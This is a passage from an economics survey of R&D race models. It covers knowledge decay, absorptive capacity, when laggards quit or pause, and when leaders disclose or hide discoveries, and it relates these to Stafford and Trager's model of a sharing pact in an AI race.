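Other payoff rules give different totals. *Competition, Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (Steinmetz, 2008) models two firms that sell the same product and compete on price. Better technology lowers a firm's costs. The laggard earns nothing, and the leader earns 1 − e^(−G), where G is the gap between them. That is 0.95 at a gap of 3, 0.86 at a gap of 2 and zero at a tie. Under this rule, the pair would earn about 9 percent less profit with the pact's final stocks than with the race's.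 Full sharing would eliminate their profit, though their customers would pay lower prices.

Sharing can also create benefit. If both players could use the same unit fully without reducing each other's benefit, every unit would bring 0.9 to each player that held it. The total benefit would be 11.7 per period after the race, 12.6 after the pact and 14.4 after full sharing. Stafford and Trager's rule lies between these cases, and it suits knowledge whose value comes largely from competing with a rival.

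### When knowledge speeds up research

In Stafford and Trager's model, knowledge brings income but does not help a player make its next discovery. A leader with 50 units has the same ν as one with 5. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, assumed instead that past research helps a firm succeed and that firms gradually forget what they have learned. Time is continuous in his model, and a firm with knowledge stock A and research effort R follows two equations:

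- change in A per year = R − dA
- hazard rate = mR + wA^s

Here d is the rate at which knowledge decays. The constants m and w set how much present effort and past knowledge contribute to the chance of success, and s sets how the contribution of knowledge grows with the stock. Each extra unit adds the same amount if s = 1, while doubling the stock quadruples its contribution if s = 2.

In Doraszelski's main examples, d is 0.2, so a firm that stopped researching would lose half its stock of knowledge in about three and a half years. A firm might lose knowledge because experienced researchers leave. The same equation fits a laboratory growing bacterial cultures, if A is the number of experiments still in progress and d is the rate at which they finish.

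Subtracting the laggard's equation from the leader's gives the change in the gap:

change in gap per year = leader's R − laggard's R − dG

Decay narrows the gap much as a transfer does, because the player with more knowledge loses a larger amount. With a gap of 2 and a decay rate of d = 0.2, the leader's effort has to exceed the laggard's by 0.4 to keep the gap at 2.

The leader in this model often works less than the laggard, because of what Doraszelski calls the pure knowledge effect. A firm with a large stock of knowledge already has a good chance of success from its past work, so it can cut back. He solved the model numerically for 1,458 combinations of parameters, half with s = 1 and half with s = 2, and set aside a few percent because of numerical problems. With s = 1, the laggard always spent more than the leader, whatever their stocks.

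With s = 2, the laggard spent more than the leader at every pair of unequal stocks in only 13 percent of the combinations. Knowledge has increasing returns in this case, so a firm with a moderate stock has a stronger reason to add to it than a firm with very little. A laggard may therefore try to catch up only once it has built up a fair amount of knowledge. The gap still shrank from every starting position in 68 percent of these combinations, because decay could narrow it even when the laggard spent less.

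A laggard that eventually catches up in knowledge still has less than an even chance of winning the race. In one of Doraszelski's examples with s = 1, the leader starts with one and a half times the knowledge stock at which both firms eventually settle, and the laggard starts with none. The laggard works harder than the leader throughout, but wins only 14 percent of the races that end almost immediately and about 28 percent overall. The leader can ease off because doing so reduces its advantage only slightly.

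These results differ from those in models of races divided into stages, where the laggard usually spends less than the leader. In *An R&D Race with Learning and Forgetting*, an early version of the paper, Doraszelski (2001) called the stages in such models "mere labels" because reaching one does not make a firm any better at research. But his own result depends on adding the contributions of past and present research, so a firm with an enormous stock of knowledge could win without doing any more research. If the two contributions were multiplied, knowledge would be useless without current effort, and Doraszelski suggested that leaders might then have more reason to work than laggards.

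Steinmetz models technology and experience separately. A firm's technology improves one step at a time and never decays, while its experience raises its hazard rate and does decay. Leaders work harder as their lead grows if experience has no effect, but less hard if it does, which gives laggards a better chance to catch up.

Steinmetz also contrasted this step-by-step progress with earlier models in which one success brings the laggard level with the leader. Under that rule, the race in the table would stand at (6, 6) after period 2 and end at (8, 7). A laggard ten units behind could catch up as easily as one a single unit behind, so the size of the gap, which determines whether Stafford and Trager's pact can work, would matter much less.

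Stafford and Trager's stocks never decay, and each unit keeps providing the same benefit even after the race ends. In practice, a discovery can lose value when a newer one replaces it. With ν = 0.4 and a constant gap of 2, the unit a leader hands over is five periods old on average. If a unit's benefit fell by 10 percent each period, a five-period-old unit would provide about 60 percent of its original benefit. The leader would give up less by sharing, but the laggard would also have less reason to accept.

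### Discoveries of different sizes

All units are equal in Stafford and Trager's model, and both players know what a unit is. Stafford and Trager did not try to measure units in the real world, but suggested that a leader might hand over all its research up to a certain date, or disclose agreed milestones on a schedule.

Sharing discoveries once they reach a fixed age would not keep the gap constant. If the leader always shared everything more than five periods old, the gap would equal the number of discoveries it had made in the last five periods. With ν = 0.4, the gap would average 2, but it would be exactly 2 only 35 percent of the time. It would be zero 8 percent of the time and 4 or 5 about 9 percent of the time. Since the pact in Stafford and Trager's main example works only at a gap of 2, this variation could break it.

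Discoveries of unequal size can also change what players do next. Curello (2023), in *Incentives for Collective Innovation*, studied a group that shares one stock, equal to the starting stock plus the sizes of all discoveries, whoever made them. The gap between members is therefore always zero, and nobody has to decide on a transfer. Members divide their effort between using the technology and improving it. As the technology gets better, they give up more income by doing research.

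In one of Curello's examples, a group has five members and its discoveries are nearly all tiny, with an average size of 0.01, but one in a hundred has a size of 5. A member that only uses the technology earns an income equal to the stock. Solving Curello's equations gives the following behaviour at two levels of the stock:

| Common stock | Share of effort spent on research | Each member's expected payoff |
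|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2 | 92% | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.56 |

If small improvements raised the stock from 0.2 to 0.5, everyone would be worse off, because the members would nearly stop looking for the big discovery. They would stop completely at about 0.6, although the group would do best if they all continued at full effort until about 3. They would stop too early because each member compares the cost of research with its own benefit and ignores the benefit to the other four.

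Curello proved that a discovery cannot hurt the group in this way if all discoveries have the same size, or if research does not become more costly as the stock grows. Both conditions hold in Stafford and Trager's model. When neither holds, letting members discard small discoveries can raise both their effort and their payoffs, even though this wastes useful knowledge.

### More than one line of research

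Stafford and Trager's units form a single line, in which each discovery builds directly on the one before. A laggard with 5 units therefore holds the same first 5 units as the leader, and the shared stock equals the laggard's stock. Stafford and Trager intended a stock of knowledge to represent a particular domain within AI, not the whole field.

In the model, only the leader has knowledge to share, but if the players worked on different problems, each could know something the other does not. Suppose the laggard's two discoveries in the table were in a different line of research from the leader's. The final stocks would still be 8 and 5, but the players would have in common only the 3 units they both started with. Together they would hold 10 different units, worth 9.0 per period instead of 7.2.

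The pair would then lose new knowledge if the laggard stopped its research. With δ = 0.95, a new unit worth 0.9 in every later period has a present value of 17.1. A 40 percent chance of finding one is worth 6.84, while an idle laggard saves the pair only 1.5 per period in research and expected accidents. Leaving aside the breakthrough, the pact would make the pair worse off. It therefore makes most sense where the laggard would mainly repeat the leader's work.

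### What a laggard needs in order to learn

When the leader transfers a unit in Stafford and Trager's model, the laggard can use all of it in the next period, even if it has done no research for years. Research on firms gives reason to doubt this. Cohen and Levinthal's *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) defines the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. Cohen and Levinthal argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows about related subjects, and that firms build it partly by doing their own research.

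They drew on studies of individual learning. In one, students who knew the programming language Pascal learned another, LISP, much more effectively than students who had never programmed. Other studies suggested that people need sustained practice with a subject, not just brief exposure, before what they learned helps with later problems.

Absorptive capacity also changes the effect of spillovers. If a firm could pick up its rivals' discoveries without effort, it would have less reason to do research. Cohen and Levinthal (1989) showed in *Innovation and Learning* that spillovers may instead increase research spending, because firms need to do research to learn from others. Leahy and Neary (2007) built a general model in which a firm's own research lowers its costs directly and also helps it absorb its rivals' findings.

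*Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) uses a strict version of this idea, based on a 2006 model by Halmenschlager, in a laboratory experiment. In each period, a firm chooses an effort of 0, 1 or 2 and adds that number to its knowledge. If both firms choose at least 1, each also gains one extra unit from the other. Starting from stocks of (5, 3), if both firms choose 1, the stocks become (7, 5). If the leader chooses 1 and the laggard chooses 0, they become (6, 3). Because both firms gain the extra unit, it brings them closer to the finish without changing the gap between them.

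If an idle laggard could absorb nothing, the pact in the table would end at (8, 3) instead of (8, 6), and the laggard would have given up its research for nothing. If it could absorb half of what it received, the leader would have to send two units for each discovery to keep the gap at 2.

An agreement could allow for this. Stafford and Trager suggested that a laggard might continue research in related areas that did not bring it too close to the forbidden breakthrough, just as states without nuclear weapons may research civilian nuclear technology. They also counted training another country's scientists as a form of technology sharing. Cohen and Levinthal listed training and manufacturing experience among the ways a firm can build absorptive capacity, so a laggard that used the technology it received might keep some of its ability to learn.

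The laggard's ability to do research also matters to the leader, which keeps sharing partly because the laggard could start racing again. In the model, a laggard that resumes research has the same ν as before, however long it has been idle. Cohen and Levinthal argued that a firm that neglects a field early on may be unable to build capability in it later. If years without research had permanently halved the laggard's ν from 0.4 to 0.2, its chance of winning a race from two units behind, with θ = 0.1, would fall from 24 percent to about 1 percent, and the leader would risk little by breaking the pact.

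## When does a racer invest, pause or give up?

Research costs money in every period, so a player that gets no help from its rival must keep deciding whether to continue. The models differ on how much falling behind should affect that decision. In some, a laggard that is one day behind quits at once, while in others it keeps researching from a hopeless position. The outcome depends largely on whether the laggard can overtake the leader and whether its research earns anything before the race ends.

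### Why a small lead can end a race

Fudenberg and colleagues began with two firms whose hazard rates depend only on experience, meaning the time each has spent on research. Both gain experience at the same pace, so the firm that starts first stays ahead as long as it keeps working. The other firm can still win, because discovery is partly luck.

In an invented example that fits their assumptions, the prize is $10 million, research costs $3 million a year, and a firm's yearly hazard rate is one fifth of its years of experience. A firm working alone needs 2.8 years on average and expects a profit of about $1.6 million. If two firms start together and both race to the end, each wins half the time and spends about $5.9 million on average. Each therefore expects to lose about $0.9 million, so only one can profitably stay in the race.

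If one firm starts a day early, the other quits on its first day, although it would have had almost an even chance of winning. Each firm would need a little over four months to gain enough experience for the rest of the race to be worth its remaining cost. The leader would reach that point slightly before the laggard and would then stay whatever the laggard did. The laggard, still facing an expected loss, would have to quit. Both firms can foresee this. Just before that point, the leader would accept a small loss because its rival was about to leave, so the laggard would do better to leave even sooner. The same reasoning applies at every earlier moment, back to the start.

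This argument fails if the prize is large enough for both firms to expect a profit. With a prize of $15 million, each would expect to make about $1.6 million, and both would race to the end. The argument also fails if the laggard can get ahead.

### How a laggard can overtake

In the two-stage race of Fudenberg and colleagues, the leader may quit if the firm behind it completes the first stage first. Two firms can therefore compete for a while even when only one can stay in the race in the long run.

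The laggard's chance to drive the leader out by overtaking it may not last. As the leader gains experience in the first stage, it becomes more willing to continue even if the laggard finishes that stage first. Once overtaking would no longer make the leader quit, it is worth less to the laggard. Depending on the costs and the prize, the laggard may quit at the start, research until a certain date and then quit, or continue past that date.

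In the version with late news, neither firm sees the other's choice until the period is over. Each period, a firm can take one step or pay more than twice as much to take two. A firm two or more steps behind quits, because even a double step would leave it behind, and in this model being one step behind is worth nothing on average.

A laggard only one step behind sometimes takes the risk of trying to catch up. Suppose the prize is 100, one step costs 5 and two cost 12, and the leader has three steps to go while the laggard has four. The laggard would take two steps and draw level if the leader were certain to take one, but would quit if the leader were certain to take two, and the leader would then have paid for the second step unnecessarily. In equilibrium both firms therefore choose at random. To guard against a challenge, the leader takes two steps 68 percent of the time, even though the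 laggard quits 96 percent of the time.

### How effort depends on position

In the races modeled by Grossman and Shapiro and by Harris and Vickers, the leader generally works harder than the laggard. The reason is visible in the numbers from a similar race that Vickers solved in his doctoral thesis, *Patent Races and Market Structure* (1985).

Suppose two firms each need two steps to win a prize of 100, the cost of research rises with the square of effort, and there is no discounting. At the start, each firm's position is worth 26. When one firm finishes a step, its position rises to 62 and its rival's falls to 8. If the rival then catches up, both positions are worth 33.

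In this model, a firm's effort is proportional to what it would gain by finishing its current step. The leader would gain 38 by winning, and the laggard would gain 25 by catching up, so the leader works about one and a half times as hard. If the laggard catches up, so that both firms have one step left, each would gain 67 by winning, and both work much harder.

The next table shows effort in a three-step race, relative to a prize of 1. It also shows the leader's chance of winning, calculated from Vickers's effort figures.

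| Steps left (leader, laggard) | Leader's effort | Laggard's effort | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3, 3 (level) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 50% |
| 2, 3 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 77% |
| 2, 2 (level) | 0.36 | 0.36 | 50% |
| 1, 3 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 94% |
| 1, 2 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 80% |
| 1, 1 (level) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 50% |

When its rival has three steps left, a leader works harder with two steps left than with one. A leader's effort can therefore depend more on how close its rival is than on how close it is to finishing.

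Vickers also solved a tug-of-war, in which the winner is the first firm to get a set number of steps ahead. If that number is large, a leader two steps ahead works half as hard as it would if the firms were level, and the laggard works an eighth as hard. When the lead is three steps, the leader works an eighth as hard and the laggard a sixty-fourth. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that this kind of discouragement can stop players from spending the whole value of the prize, even in a contest that could go on forever.

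Neither firm ever quits in these two models, because a tiny amount of research costs almost nothing. In Grossman and Shapiro's model, a firm must also pay a fixed cost for as long as it stays active. Suppose we add such a cost to the two-step race, and each firm would spend about 3 percent of the prize on it during a final step in which the two are level. The laggard then quits as soon as it falls behind, and the leader, with no rival left, puts in about 40 percent less effort than it did at the start.

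Grossman and Shapiro call this the diminished rivalry effect. Discounting has the opposite effect, because a firm that has moved closer to the prize has more reason to hurry. In their simulations, a leader whose rival had quit sped up if the interest rate was high. A laggard that stayed in the race usually slowed down and never sped up, though they constructed a separate example where it does. In many of Doraszelski's races, by contrast, the laggard works harder than the leader.

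### Perpetual and Limited Races

In Stafford and Trager's model, players choose only whether to research, and their knowledge brings in income throughout the race. If they ignore each other's past conduct, two kinds of race are possible. In a Perpetual Race, both research in every period until somebody wins. In a Limited Race, the laggard quits once the gap reaches a certain size and never resumes, because it cannot narrow the gap without researching. There can also be an equilibrium in which nobody researches.

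A Perpetual Race requires that research pay even for a laggard with practically no chance of winning. The payoffs in the model make it possible to calculate when this is so. Such a laggard can discover only what the leader already knows, so each new unit brings it α/2 per period, starting in the next period. That income is worth (α/2)·δ/(1−δ) today. The laggard makes a discovery with probability ν, pays 1 for the research and expects to lose λφ through accidents. Research therefore pays if

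ν(α/2)·δ/(1−δ) ≥ 1 + λφ

With δ = 0.95, ν = 0.4 and λφ = 0.25, this becomes 3.8α ≥ 1.25, so α must be at least about 0.33. In Stafford and Trager's main example, α is 0.9. A period of research then brings the laggard an expected 3.42 at a cost of 1.25, so it keeps going however far behind it falls.

The threshold is very sensitive to patience, rising to 0.69 if δ is 0.9 and falling to 0.06 if δ is 0.99. The stakes, τ and κ, do not appear in the condition. Higher stakes can lead a laggard to stay in at a moderate gap, but not once its chance of winning is close to zero.

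Income alone gives the leader a stronger reason to research than it gives a laggard, because the leader keeps the whole benefit of a unit that only it holds. On income alone, the leader would break even at an α of about 0.16. At α = 0.25, for example, the leader would research even with no breakthrough to win, while a distant laggard would quit.

The distant laggard's research leaves the two players worse off together. The laggard's 3.42 comes entirely out of the leader's income, while the pair spends 1 on the research and expects to lose 0.5 through accidents. This transfer of income also explains why the laggard behaves differently from the one in the first model of Fudenberg and colleagues, which earns nothing unless it wins and so quits when it is a day behind.

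### Pausing while results are pending

In the models so far, a player learns at once whether its research has succeeded. *Racing with a rearview mirror* (Klein, Marlats and Ménager, 2026) studies what happens when results take time. New drugs, for instance, take a median of 7.3 years from the first human trial to approval.

They also cite the search for planets around other stars. A doctoral student who joined the search in the early 1980s risked finding that no such planets existed, or that another team was about to announce one. By 1992, when Didier Queloz began his doctorate with Michel Mayor, a decade without success had made the search look less promising but had also discouraged many competitors. Mayor and Queloz announced their discovery in 1995 and later shared a Nobel Prize for it.

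In the model, investors arrive one after another, and each has a single chance to put some or all of its budget into a project that may be impossible. Everyone can see past investments and any results that have arrived. The first investor to succeed wins a prize of 1, which ends the race. Each result arrives after a lag, L, so a new investor may lose the prize to an earlier one whose result has not yet arrived.

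Let h be the hazard rate from full investment in a possible project, c the cost of full investment per unit of time, and r the interest rate. If nobody has succeeded and the investors began with a belief p₀ that the project was possible, their belief is now

p = p₀·e^(−hK) / (p₀·e^(−hK) + 1 − p₀)

where K is the total of all investments whose results have arrived. This is the formula for learning from silence used earlier, except that pending attempts do not count. The pending attempts, which add up to J, affect the attractiveness of investing:

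attractiveness = p·e^(−hJ)

A project's attractiveness is the probability that it is possible and that no earlier investor will take the prize first. An investor puts in its whole budget if attractiveness is above a cutoff of (c/h)·e^(rL), puts in nothing if it is below, and is indifferent at the cutoff.

One of Klein and colleagues' examples, with time measured in years, has L = 1, h = 0.7, c = 0.2, r = 0.001 and p₀ = 0.4, which puts the cutoff at about 0.29. Without a lag, J would always be zero. Everyone would invest fully for about nine months, until belief fell to the cutoff, and then stop for good.

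With a lag of one year, full investment stops after slightly under six months. Belief is still 0.4 because no results have arrived, but so many attempts are pending that attractiveness has fallen to the cutoff. Nobody invests for the next six months. When the first results arrive and show no success, investment resumes at 40 percent of the full level. It gradually falls to 32 percent and stops again about six months after resuming. A third period of investment begins at the end of the second year, at 13 percent. An investor in the thirteenth month therefore invests despite being more pessimistic than one who stayed out in the eighth month.

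Investment resumes because each failed attempt removes a competitor that might have won, and this encourages new investment more than the failure discourages it by making the project look less promising. In equilibrium, new investment exactly offsets this net gain, so each investor invests p times what its predecessor invested one lag earlier. If the predecessor invested nothing, the newcomer also invests nothing, so the breaks in investment repeat.

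Investors take complete breaks only when the lag is long relative to their optimism. In this example, the breaks would disappear if the lag were shorter than about six months. They would also disappear if the lag stayed at a year but p₀ were 0.9. Investors would then put in everything for about 3.7 years, cut back to 58 percent, and keep reducing their investment without ever stopping completely.

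Klein and colleagues compare these investors with a single funding agency that pays for all the research and collects the prize whoever succeeds. Without a lag, the agency would invest as the investors do. With a lag, it would still invest the same total if no success arrived, but it would spread the money differently over time, because it can wait for results before paying for more attempts. Its investment would come in waves, however short the lag. The competing investors put in too much early on because none of them can come back later.

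This mistake can be costly. In the example with p₀ = 0.4, the investors' combined expected profit is about 1.8 percent of the prize. Interest is only 0.1 percent a year, so an agency would lose little by working in many small batches and waiting for each result, and doing so would raise the profit to roughly 2.5 percent.

Breaks can also occur when investors choose when to invest. In the equilibria that Klein and colleagues studied for this case, investors rush in together at the start, and any further rushes come exactly one lag apart, with no investment in between. A second rush requires a long enough lag and an initial belief above one half. With p₀ = 0.4, investment therefore ends after one rush, which is about 40 percent larger than all the bursts in the main model combined. Competition for the best moment also reduces every investor's expected profit to zero.

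Two other changes weaken the pattern without removing it. If investors are unsure how long the lag is, they take only finitely many breaks. If each extra unit of investment costs more than the last, investment never stops completely, though it can still rise and fall. Klein and colleagues point to evidence that American firms' research spending comes in bursts, but the costs of starting and adjusting projects could also cause the bursts.

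A different kind of delay can encourage racing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm's new capabilities stay hidden from its rival, and earn nothing, until some time after the firm develops them. The longer the delay, the bigger the lead a firm can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to break an agreement to go slowly.

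## When does a leader disclose a discovery, and when does it keep it secret?

Without a pact, the leader in Stafford and Trager's race keeps every discovery secret, because it would lose income by sharing and get nothing in return. In other races, a leader can gain from disclosing an intermediate discovery, a step towards the final goal, even if its rival promises nothing. A scientist gets credit for publishing a partial result, and a firm can patent the discovery and charge its rival a licence fee. The rival may also quit when it learns of the discovery.

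Disclosure can also hurt the leader, because the rival can use what it learns and can change its plans once it knows how far ahead the leader is. Secrecy avoids both problems but leaves the leader open to preemption, since the rival may make the same discovery and claim it.

*Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (2016) describes this choice for scientists, who secure some credit by publishing a partial result but give up any lead towards the larger goal. It cites a 2015 model by Heesen in which, under certain symmetry assumptions, sharing all partial results is the only Nash equilibrium. Models of firms often predict secrecy instead, for several reasons.

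### Why firms disclose early successes and hide later ones

Song and Zhao studied a two-stage race in which nobody knows at the start whether the first stage is possible. A firm that solves the first stage can disclose the solution and collect a reward, or hide it and start on the second stage alone. Disclosure lets the rival start on the second stage too. If the rival already has a hidden solution, the two firms split the first-stage reward. Only first-stage research costs money. A firm can quit at any time but cannot return, and its rival does not see it leave.

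In the paper's main numerical example, the first reward is 1 and the second is 0.2. With time measured in years, first-stage research costs 0.8 a year. A firm solves the first stage at a rate of 1 a year if it is possible, and the second at a rate of 0.5 a year. Both firms start with an 80 percent belief that the first stage is possible.

In equilibrium, a firm discloses a solution it finds in roughly the first five weeks and hides one it finds in the next ten. If it has found nothing after about 15 weeks, it quits.

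This follows from the choice facing a firm that has just solved the first stage while its rival has not. If it discloses, it gets a reward of 1 and an even chance of the second reward, worth 0.2, for an expected total of 1.1. If it hides the discovery, it gets both rewards, or 1.2, provided the rival quits empty-handed or the firm finishes the second stage first. If the rival solves the first stage in the meantime, the firms are level and each can expect only 0.6. Hiding therefore yields either 0.1 more than disclosing or 0.5 less, so it is better only if the rival has less than a one-in-six chance of catching up. That chance is one in six when the rival has about ten weeks left before it would quit, and higher earlier in the race.

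Disclosure near the end would also keep the rival in the race. A firm about to quit would learn that the first stage was possible, receive the solution and compete for the second reward at no further cost.

Song and Zhao derived a formula for how long the hiding period lasts. If h and g are the hazard rates in the first and second stages, and B₁ and B₂ are the two rewards, its length is

ln[h(B₁ + B₂) / (hB₁ − gB₂)] / (h + g)

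The cost of research does not affect how long firms hide solutions. If it falls from 0.8 to 0.2 a year, firms stay in the race for about 18 months but still hide solutions only in the last ten weeks. A larger second reward lengthens the hiding period. In the example, if the second reward were more than twice the first, a firm would do better to hide its solution no matter how long its rival planned to stay in the race. Song and Zhao exclude this case by assumption, so their prediction of early disclosure applies only when the first stage is valuable enough in itself.

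### When one firm does better than two

The possibility of a hidden solution also makes firms give up sooner. In the same example, the two firms together do 0.59 years of research before giving up, while a single firm would do 0.69 years. The pair solves the first stage 36 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the single firm.

The single firm quits once its belief that the stage is possible falls to 67 percent. The competing firms quit at 73 percent because each worries that its rival has already solved the first stage in secret, in which case its own solution would bring only half the rewards.

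Competition has the opposite effect when research is cheap. At a cost of 0.2 a year, the pair does slightly more research than a single firm would. Firms at that cost quit mainly because they come to doubt that the stage is possible, and this doubt grows more slowly when a rival may be hiding a success. Competition increases research when the yearly cost is below h times half the combined rewards, which is 0.6 here.

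Song and Zhao conclude, in both their preprint and the version published in 2021, that society may do better to assign a project to one firm when research is expensive. In the preprint they suggest that a defence ministry might consider this. But they measure social benefit by the chance that somebody solves the first stage, which leaves out speed. Two firms finish their attempt in 15 weeks, while one firm may take 36. A ministry in a hurry could reasonably choose two firms despite a four-point lower chance of success.

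### Keeping a rival on the wrong path

A leader may also want secrecy when its rival does not intend to quit. In *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, Kim and Poggi (2025) study two firms competing for one prize. Each firm can develop the product with an old technology or first look for a new one that would speed up development. Kim and Poggi compare this with the race for COVID-19 vaccines, in which Oxford-AstraZeneca used existing viral-vector technology while Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech used messenger RNA.

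Suppose each of two firms can develop the product at a rate of 1 a year with the old technology or 3 a year with the new one, and can discover the new technology through research at a rate of 2.5 a year. Developing the product takes a year on average with the old technology, but just under nine months if the firm first finds the new one and then uses it, so both firms begin with research.

Once one firm has the new technology, the other should switch to the old one. It then wins with probability 1/(1+3), or 25 percent. If it continues its research instead, it has a 45 percent chance of finding the new technology before the leader finishes, and then an even chance of winning, which makes 23 percent overall. The old technology is slower, but the trailing firm has little time, and the old technology requires only one success, while research requires a discovery and then a success.

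The laggard can fall back only if it knows it is behind. If the leader hides its discovery, the laggard wastes effort looking for something the leader already has, and the leader's chance of winning rises from 75 to 77 percent.

The leader can instead patent the new technology and offer the laggard a licence at a take-it-or-leave-it price. It can set a fee that leaves the laggard with exactly what it would expect from falling back, and both firms then use the new technology. Earlier models of licensing usually assume that everyone knows who holds the better technology. Kim and Poggi found that if firms can see each other's progress, the first firm to make the discovery always patents it, because it has no secret to protect.

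When progress is private, the choice depends on a legal rule called the prior-use defence, which lets a firm keep using a technology it discovered independently even if another firm has since patented it. If the defence always succeeds, a leader that hides its discovery cannot lose the right to use it.

Let each firm spend $1 million a year for as long as the race lasts, and let the prize be P million dollars. At the moment of discovery, the leader's expected payoffs, in millions of dollars, are:

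- patent and license: 0.750P − 0.08
- keep secret: 0.773P − 0.26

Secrecy raises the leader's share of the prize by about 2.3 percentage points but costs the leader about $0.17 million, mainly because the race lasts longer. Secrecy and disclosure are worth the same to the leader when the prize is about $7.7 million. Kim and Poggi define the stake as the old technology's rate times the prize, divided by a firm's yearly cost. In this example, the stake equals the prize in millions of dollars, so firms always disclose their discoveries only if the stake is below about 7.7. The stake must also be above 1, or the old technology would not be worth using.

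If the defence succeeds only half the time, a leader that hides its discovery may later have to pay for a licence to use it. Secrecy is then worth about 0.716P − 0.28, less than patenting at any stake above 1. In this example, secrecy can be more profitable than patenting only if the defence succeeds more than 80 percent of the time.

The leader may gain little from secrecy. With a prize of $10 million and a defence that always succeeds, patenting is worth $7.42 million to the leader and secrecy $7.47 million, so a modest risk of a leak could reverse the decision. Other people lose more, because secrecy delays the product from an average of two months after the discovery, with a licence, to just over three.

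### Disclosing only sometimes

Firms do not necessarily hide everything when the stake is above 7.7. If they did in the same example, both would put all their effort into research for almost ten months. By then, each would believe there was a 62.5 percent chance that the other had the new technology, and a firm still without it would move a third of its effort to the old technology. Its suspicion would then stop growing, because a rival that had the new technology would probably have finished already.

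This shift reduces the benefit of hiding. With a $10 million prize, a firm that made the discovery after this point would do slightly better to patent it if its rival still lacked the new technology. But if firms always patented their discoveries, a rival that saw no patent would keep researching with full confidence, and hiding would again be the better choice. Neither always hiding nor always patenting can therefore be an equilibrium.

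Kim and Poggi expect firms in such cases to disclose part of the time, as in *Strategic disclosure in research races* by Chatterjee, Das and Dong (2023). In that model, a firm that discloses an intermediate discovery receives a fixed payment, but rivals can copy what it discloses. Firms again withhold earlier discoveries when the reward for the final one is large. Das's University of Leicester page lists a version with Nicolas Klein as a fourth author, revised and resubmitted to the *Journal of Economic Theory*.

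Kim and Poggi proved that complete secrecy can be an equilibrium when research is slow relative to the gain from the new technology. If the new technology had a development rate of 5, research had a rate of 2, and a prior-use defence always succeeded, firms would disclose all discoveries when the stake was below 5.8 and hide them all when it was above 5.8.

### Disclosing to drive a rival out

In Kim and Poggi's model, the laggard always stays in the race because the old technology remains profitable. Where continuing is more expensive, a leader may disclose a result to make its rival quit. Gill studied this motive in *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (2004 working paper, revised and published in 2008).

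In Gill's model, a leader has an intermediate result whose quality is between 0 and 1, and only the leader knows that quality. The rival will soon have a result too. Each firm then decides whether to pay for development, which turns a result into a product. On average, the product's value is halfway between the result's quality and 1. If both firms develop products, competition reduces the value of each by a fixed proportion.

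The leader can publish its result at a very small cost before the rival decides. A leader about to abandon the project would have no reason to incur even that cost, so publication shows that the leader intends to continue. Publication also helps a rival with a weaker result close part of the gap.

Suppose development costs 0.6, competition removes 20 percent of each product's value, and publication closes half the gap. Gill's equations then give the following behaviour:

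| Quality of the leader's result | Leader's choice |
|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Abandon the project |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | Continue and publish |
| Above 0.67 | Continue in secret |

After the leader publishes, the rival knows it will face competition and continues only if its own result, with the leader's help, is at least 0.5. If the leader publishes nothing, the rival can't tell whether the leader has given up or has an excellent result, which are equally likely here. The rival then continues with any result of at least 0.33.

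Publishing a result of 0.4 therefore drives out every rival with a result between 0.33 and 0.5, and it doesn't help weaker rivals enough to keep them in the race. Publishing a result of 0.9 would backfire, because a rival with a result of 0.1 could use it to reach 0.5 and stay in. If publication closed only a quarter of the gap between a rival and the leader, the leader would publish even its best results.

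The strategy works only if it is uncertain whether the rival will continue. When development is cheap, both firms continue whatever happens, so publishing would only help the rival. When development is very expensive, publishing always makes the rival quit, so a leader can publish any result good enough to justify continuing.

When competition is strong and costs are moderate, the leader has no reason to publish its result. A rival that expects the leader to continue becomes so cautious that the leader can profitably continue even if the result is poor. The rival knows this, so it assumes, without being told, that the leader is continuing.

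Gill suggests Boeing's 7E7 Dreamliner as a possible example of such signalling. In January 2003, Boeing said that giving the planned aircraft a designation signalled its commitment to developing it, and it later released technical details such as the use of composite materials for most of the structure. Developing a new airliner is expensive enough that a rival might reconsider competing. But firms also announce products early to persuade customers to wait, so a firm's purpose cannot be inferred from an announcement alone.

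### Publishing to raise the bar for a patent

Publication can also affect which inventions qualify for a patent, because an invention must be a sufficient advance over prior art, the knowledge already public. Parchomovsky's *Publish or Perish* (2000) argues that a firm may therefore do better by publishing to block a rival's patent than by trying to win the race. Losing the race could cost the firm much of its revenue or drive it out of the market.

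In *Strategic Disclosure in the Patent System* (2000), Baker, Lichtman and Kraus found that disclosure suits a laggard only if it has little chance of overtaking the leader. A laggard with better prospects would spoil a patent that it might win.

*Disclosure And Investment As Strategies In The Patent Race* (Baker, Lichtman and Mezzetti, 2000) considers firms that still want the patent. Publication prolongs their race because an invention must then be better to win. *Disclosure as a Strategy in the Patent Race* (Baker and Mezzetti, 2005) develops the argument further.

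A laggard can raise its chance of winning a patent by publishing its work, as an invented example shows. Suppose a patent requires five steps beyond what is public, the leader has completed four and the laggard two, and either firm is equally likely to complete the next step. The laggard wins only if it completes three steps before the leader completes one, so its chance is 12.5 percent. If the laggard publishes its two steps, the patent requires seven in all. The laggard then needs to complete five more before the leader completes three, and its chance rises to 23 percent. The leader learns nothing from the publication because it had already completed both steps.

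The race also lasts 5.3 steps on average instead of 1.75. The laggard gains from publishing only if its research costs less than about 3 percent of the prize per step.

A leader can also make the race so long and costly that a laggard gives up. This is riskier for the leader, because it too has further to go and loses part of its advantage if the laggard stays.

Baker and colleagues present evidence that IBM made disclosures of this kind. According to figures that Gill cites, one in six patents issued to IBM from 1996 to 2001 referred to an earlier disclosure in the company's own technical bulletin. So IBM published in areas where it also sought patents, which is hard to explain if it published only to stop others from patenting what it did not want to patent itself. The figures are not enough to establish that IBM meant to prolong a race.

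Firms might also settle the matter privately. Baker and Lichtman considered a bargain in which the laggard agrees not to publish in return for a favourable licence from whoever eventually gets the patent.

Patent rules can encourage disclosure that slows later work. In *Research Races*, Llambias and Murphy (2026) found that high patent fees discourage firms from patenting parts of an innovation separately and encourage them to continue development. *Preemption Games with Private Information* concludes that stronger patent rights do not necessarily increase disclosure by firms whose technology improves in secret.

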